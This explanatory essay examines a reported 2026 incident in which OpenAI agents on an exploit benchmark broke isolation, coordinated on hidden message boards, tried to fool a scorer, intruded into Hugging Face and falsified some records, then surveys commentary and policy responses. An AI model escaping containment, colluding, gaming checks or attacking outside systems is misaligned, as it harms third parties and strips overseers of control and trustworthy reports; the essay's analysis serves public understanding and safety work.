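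Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further than Mitchell. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), he calls AGI an illusion that distracts governments. He attributes the illusion to three fallacies: that machine intelligence can be unlimited, that machines will have human goals such as self-preservation, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited physical power. According to Malone, who summarised the article for the university, the alternative is focused rules for each field, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with copyright.

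Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They therefore favored resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over policies designed to prevent superintelligence. They argued that restricting who may develop AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

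### What happened in July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a secret piece of text. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

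Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, found a way to leave messages in a software store the agents shared, and asked for ideas. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a plan.

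The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret text for any task. But a paper about ExploitGym led them to believe that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by handing in the text.

As part of this effort, they targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scorer. After they got in on 11 July, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined the attack. Early the next day, a large share of them stopped simultaneously, probably because something at OpenAI shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

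When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

### What the agents were trying to do

The first explanation was that the agents broke in to steal the answers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote this soon after the disclosure, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* described the agents as looking for an answer key. This was a natural guess because a student who breaks into a teacher's office before an exam is usually after the answers.

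Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. They had AI systems sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
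| See what might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The answer-key explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The Platformer journalist who had repeated it corrected himself after the report came out.

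These figures are less reliable than they look because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign of deception but admit they might have missed it.

Other commentators suggested more elaborate human motives. In a post titled *The Hugging Face episode reveals cult-like behavior of AI agents*, the physicist Singham (2026) compares the agents to a cult. Some of the messages do read that way. Agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances, and asked them to accept "permadeath" for the good of the collective. One agent with most of its budget left objected that it would be throwing away its chance, but gave in when others urged it to go ahead.

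But many of these volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the secret text, so helping the others would barely affect their own scores. Another agent judged that its experiment wasn't worth the risk and deleted it minutes before submitting its work. This looks more like a calculation about points than devotion. Some agents helped without any benefit to themselves, though, so self-interest does not explain everything.

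### Where the motives came from

In an interview with Patel, Cotra defended using words such as "motive" and "goal" for the agents. She argued that pretraining on human text gives a model concepts like sacrifice and the collective, and that reinforcement learning then rewards it for succeeding at difficult tasks, which produces software that pursues goals inventively. But she considers the agents' drives alien in many ways.

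As Cotra describes it, OpenAI's own investigation supports the view that the agents' behaviour came from training. The company had trained agents to work together through an approved tool. In some training runs, it seems to have inadvertently rewarded them for setting up message boards in the same software store, or for trying to break out of their test environments. No agent could have practised the whole attack on Hugging Face, so the agents must have combined learned habits with a general ability to plan.

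Patel asked why the agents cared about a score that could no longer change their training. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only during training would be useless to customers, so its developer would keep retraining until the model tried hard everywhere. The eagerness to score well therefore carries over into tests and ordinary use, as one would expect from Karpathy's account of the pressures that shape models.

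The impossibility of the tasks also mattered. Patel had suspected that a test about hacking led the models to act like criminals, but Cotra pointed to an agent that also broke out and cheated after OpenAI gave it a biology task without a working version of a tool it needed. A proper test would repeat the July experiment with different impossible tasks, but OpenAI has shut down the main model involved and says nobody can evaluate it.

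Patel compared the agents to children raised in a military orphanage and beaten for failing at impossible tasks. The comparison makes their persistence easier to understand, but it also suggests fear and suffering, for which the records are poor evidence. He had better grounds for warning against the assumption that a conspiracy of AI agents would fall apart as a human one might. A thousand people who disagree will probably include an informer, but copies of one model may all make the same decision if they are given similar instructions.

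### Testing the pictures

The agents in the July attack did not need human-like minds to cause serious trouble, and OpenAI had not presented either of the models behind them as having one. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still doing badly on ARC-AGI-3 under official conditions. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anyone waiting for a human-like machine would have seen little reason to act before the attack.

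The case also gives little support to the fear of a machine with a human hunger for power, and Mueller is right that human ambition explains the agents' behavior poorly. The agents did seek passwords and wider access, sometimes without a definite use for them, but these are useful for almost any goal, including getting a good mark. Cotra says the agents barely thought about humans, and several ended their own runs to help the others, which does not fit a drive for self-preservation.

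His argument is weaker if he concludes that danger from machines' own actions is mostly an illusion. A trained goal was enough to lead the agents to attack a company unconnected to the test. Rules for each field would also have been hard to apply to this case, since it happened in a developer's internal test and involved neither medicine nor copyright. A law against computer intrusion can apply afterwards, but it does not specify how a developer should run tens of thousands of agents safely.

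Product rules have a similar gap. Governments apply them mainly to things companies sell, and OpenAI was not selling the main model. The agents' message board, with its assignments and vetoes, somewhat resembled the bureaucracies in Mitchell's other comparison, but no people worked in it and nobody at OpenAI had set it up.

### Normal accident or warning shot

Several commentators thought the incident called for ordinary engineering discipline. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with closely connected parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself onto about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm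 had no mind either, and one response was to create a computer emergency team.

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers thought the attack was loud, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to the words "cheating" and "hacking" because OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and they followed a logical path to an outside server. The restrictions were certainly inadequate, but "cheating" still seems a fair word, because the instructions allowed only one approach and, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

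In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on control, liability and standards for the organisations that run the agents.

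The weeks before the attack give them a good argument. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared software store, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store, erased the old messages and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to communicate. Better isolation might have prevented everything that followed, whatever the agents' goals were.

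The same events also worry people who doubt that control will be enough. After OpenAI removed one message board, the agents promptly built another. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that the result would have been a serious felony if a person had done it.

Cotra wrote that six months earlier, agents' cheating typically took minutes or hours. The agents in the intrusion pursued projects for days, collected resources for general use and took risks for one another. She suspects their lack of interest in humans was fragile. They chose their projects after reading that an automatic scorer would check their records. If they had read that people would check, they might have put the same effort into deceiving people. They had already experimented with falsifying their records, and about 7% of the records that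 investigators examined contained some false output, mostly small, obvious tests.

That prediction remains untested, and getting from these agents to an AI takeover requires further assumptions about their abilities and the companies' security. But it does not depend on the agents becoming more human. An agent could learn to avoid detection because doing so helps it succeed, which is also why these agents studied the scorer.

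Both camps have reason to want better containment now, but they disagree about whether it will keep working as agents improve. The July intrusion is only limited evidence on that question, because OpenAI's containment had obvious holes.

### What companies and governments did next

| Response in 2026 | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release, August and September | Observed behaviour and possible cyber capability |
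| OpenAI's reporting system, September | Observed behaviour |
| METR's proposal for independent investigations | Observed behaviour |
| Dario Amodei's call to pace development, September | Capability growing faster than safety work |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary commitments by the companies that signed |

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. It stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI did not need to judge whether the model had reached human level to make any of these decisions. GPT-6.2 appeared in ARC Prize's results in November, so the halt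 to work on its most capable models had at least partly ended by then.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk seldom agree on regulation but all called for slower development, which made some people suspicious of their motives. Slower development could help safety work catch up, but it could also benefit companies that are already ahead.

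On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The measures reported in the press are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Despite the accord's name, these measures apply before superintelligence exists. They are not legally enforceable.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defined loss of control by a system's behaviour that same month. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the panel considers control lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition covers the July agents whether or not they have minds, and it would also cover a system far less capable than a person.

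The drawback is that somebody has to notice the behaviour. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that agents were using unapproved message boards in training from May, two months before the attack. Cotra told Patel that no industry-wide or compulsory process existed for tracking such incidents. The European law does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear how far that duty covers a model used only inside a company. Nothing reported about the July attack comes close to meeting New York's definition of a catastrophic risk.

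METR's proposal would help identify causes. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would examine whether agents had colluded or deceived people, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. They would also judge whether the developer's remedy addressed the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it could not replace a developer's own monitoring.

OpenAI's new reporting system began in September with six more incidents. On 18 November, the company disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist hidden malicious instructions, whereas a person who did the same would probably be a spy or a thief.
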